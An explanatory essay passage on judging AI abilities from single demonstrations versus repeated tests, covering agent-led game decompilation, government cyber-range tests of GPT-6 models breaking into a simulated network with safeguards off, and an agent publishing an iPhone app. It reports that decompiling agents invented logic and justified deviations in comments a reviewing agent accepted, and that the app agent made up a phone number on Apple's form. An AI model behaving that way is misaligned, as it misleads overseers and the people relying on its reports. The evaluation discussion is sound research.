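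The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple reads of the game's settings with a far slower method. The reviewing agent had the original game to compare against, but nobody had defined what counted as correct. It accepted many deviations because the other agents had justified them in comments. Heumann concluded that the project needed an automatic pass-or-fail check.

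Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009) and reports that 83% of functions now match the original byte for byte. That is much stronger evidence than a working menu, but it doesn't measure how much of the game works, because a function with different bytes may still behave correctly.

A match doesn't show that the source code is readable, which matters to people who want to modify the game. An agent could produce a match by copying the original's machine code into the new source, so a project has to forbid that. Encounter complained that decomp.dev's progress counter, once a fun way to motivate volunteers, had turned the work into a "hollow numbers game". Others had rushed out barely working versions of games while volunteers were still decompiling them.

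Credit is also hard to divide between the AI and the people involved. TechSpot points out that many of the recent successes build on five or six years of volunteers' work, and that AI mostly finished the final part. A complete match proves that the source code is right, but not that an AI could have written it from scratch.

### One successful break-in

When an ability is dangerous, people often want to know first whether an AI model has it at all. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. On 1 December 2026, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

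The conditions matter as much as the result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. But nobody had planted a way in, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had been through a security design review.

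Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The first success was enough to show that the model could complete the test under these conditions. The other 11 show that it wasn't a fluke, since 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate above about 78%. But more runs of the same kind couldn't show how the model would perform with its safeguards on, or against a company whose security staff were watching.

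An earlier result shows how easily testers could miss such an ability. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. If its true success rate was 30%, testers would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability with one run and about a 4% chance with nine. Even ten straight failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, so failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than passing is that it has one.

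Some tests of dangerous abilities therefore count a task as solved if the model manages it at least once. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, does this for one set of challenges, where the model solved 20 of 22. For another set it gives the average success rate, which was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting a single success makes sense for an attacker who can fail repeatedly and will know when an attempt has worked. It isn't enough for the hairdresser, who can't run a Saturday 20 times and keep the best one.

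### The case for taking demonstrations seriously

The strongest case for demonstrations is that they can reveal an ability before it becomes common, when there is still time to prepare. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for giving an agent a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and then examining closely what it did. Their examples include the C compiler from February.

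They argue that benchmarks can make agents look too weak. An agent may fail because a website requires it to prove it is human, or because a service limits how often it can send requests. Someone watching a single run can remove such obstacles, but nobody can do that for hundreds of tasks. Long runs are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. One success can show what is possible, but researchers need large samples to measure average performance.

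Benchmarks can also make agents look too strong. Developers can train a model to do any task that researchers can specify precisely enough to grade automatically, so the model's score may rise faster than its usefulness elsewhere.

To try out their approach, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 publish an iPhone app. They kept the app to a simple breathing exercise because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the paperwork. It built the app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

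People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and most of the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing because the same method could flood its store with apps.

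This single success was a valuable warning to Apple but much weaker evidence that the app was good. The sound switch did nothing, and a picture in the store listing had obvious formatting errors. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form. The researchers discovered this only when they read the agent's records, and Apple had approved the app anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues list the main objections themselves. Other researchers can't easily repeat such a test, and with so few runs, luck may affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. The more people help, the harder it is to tell what the agent achieved. Almost every published test they surveyed lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of the costs. They want researchers to publish all four, and to report success rates per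 dollar or over many tries where they can afford it.

Kelly and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks already focus on the most a model can do, and that companies deciding whether to use one need to know how often it fails at simple things. This is a good reason to test consistency before deployment, but it doesn't address the point about early warning. Both kinds of test are useful, and Kapoor and Rabanser each worked on both the paper about demonstrations and the one about reliability.

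A better objection is that early warnings don't have to come from single runs. The institute's ten attempts in April revealed a new ability and showed that it wasn't yet dependable. Researchers should make ten attempts when they can afford to. But ten runs of the C compiler project would have cost about $200,000, and ignoring the one that Anthropic paid for would be a mistake.

Warnings can also be false. Kapoor and colleagues say only that abilities seen under favourable conditions "may soon become widespread", and some may depend on human help that nobody else can supply. But waiting for dependable performance leaves less time to prepare. Eight months after Claude Mythos Preview succeeded three times on a small, weakly defended network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on a much better protected one. According to Constantin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling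 organisations to reassess their resilience now. Organisations that had started in April would have had eight more months to do so.
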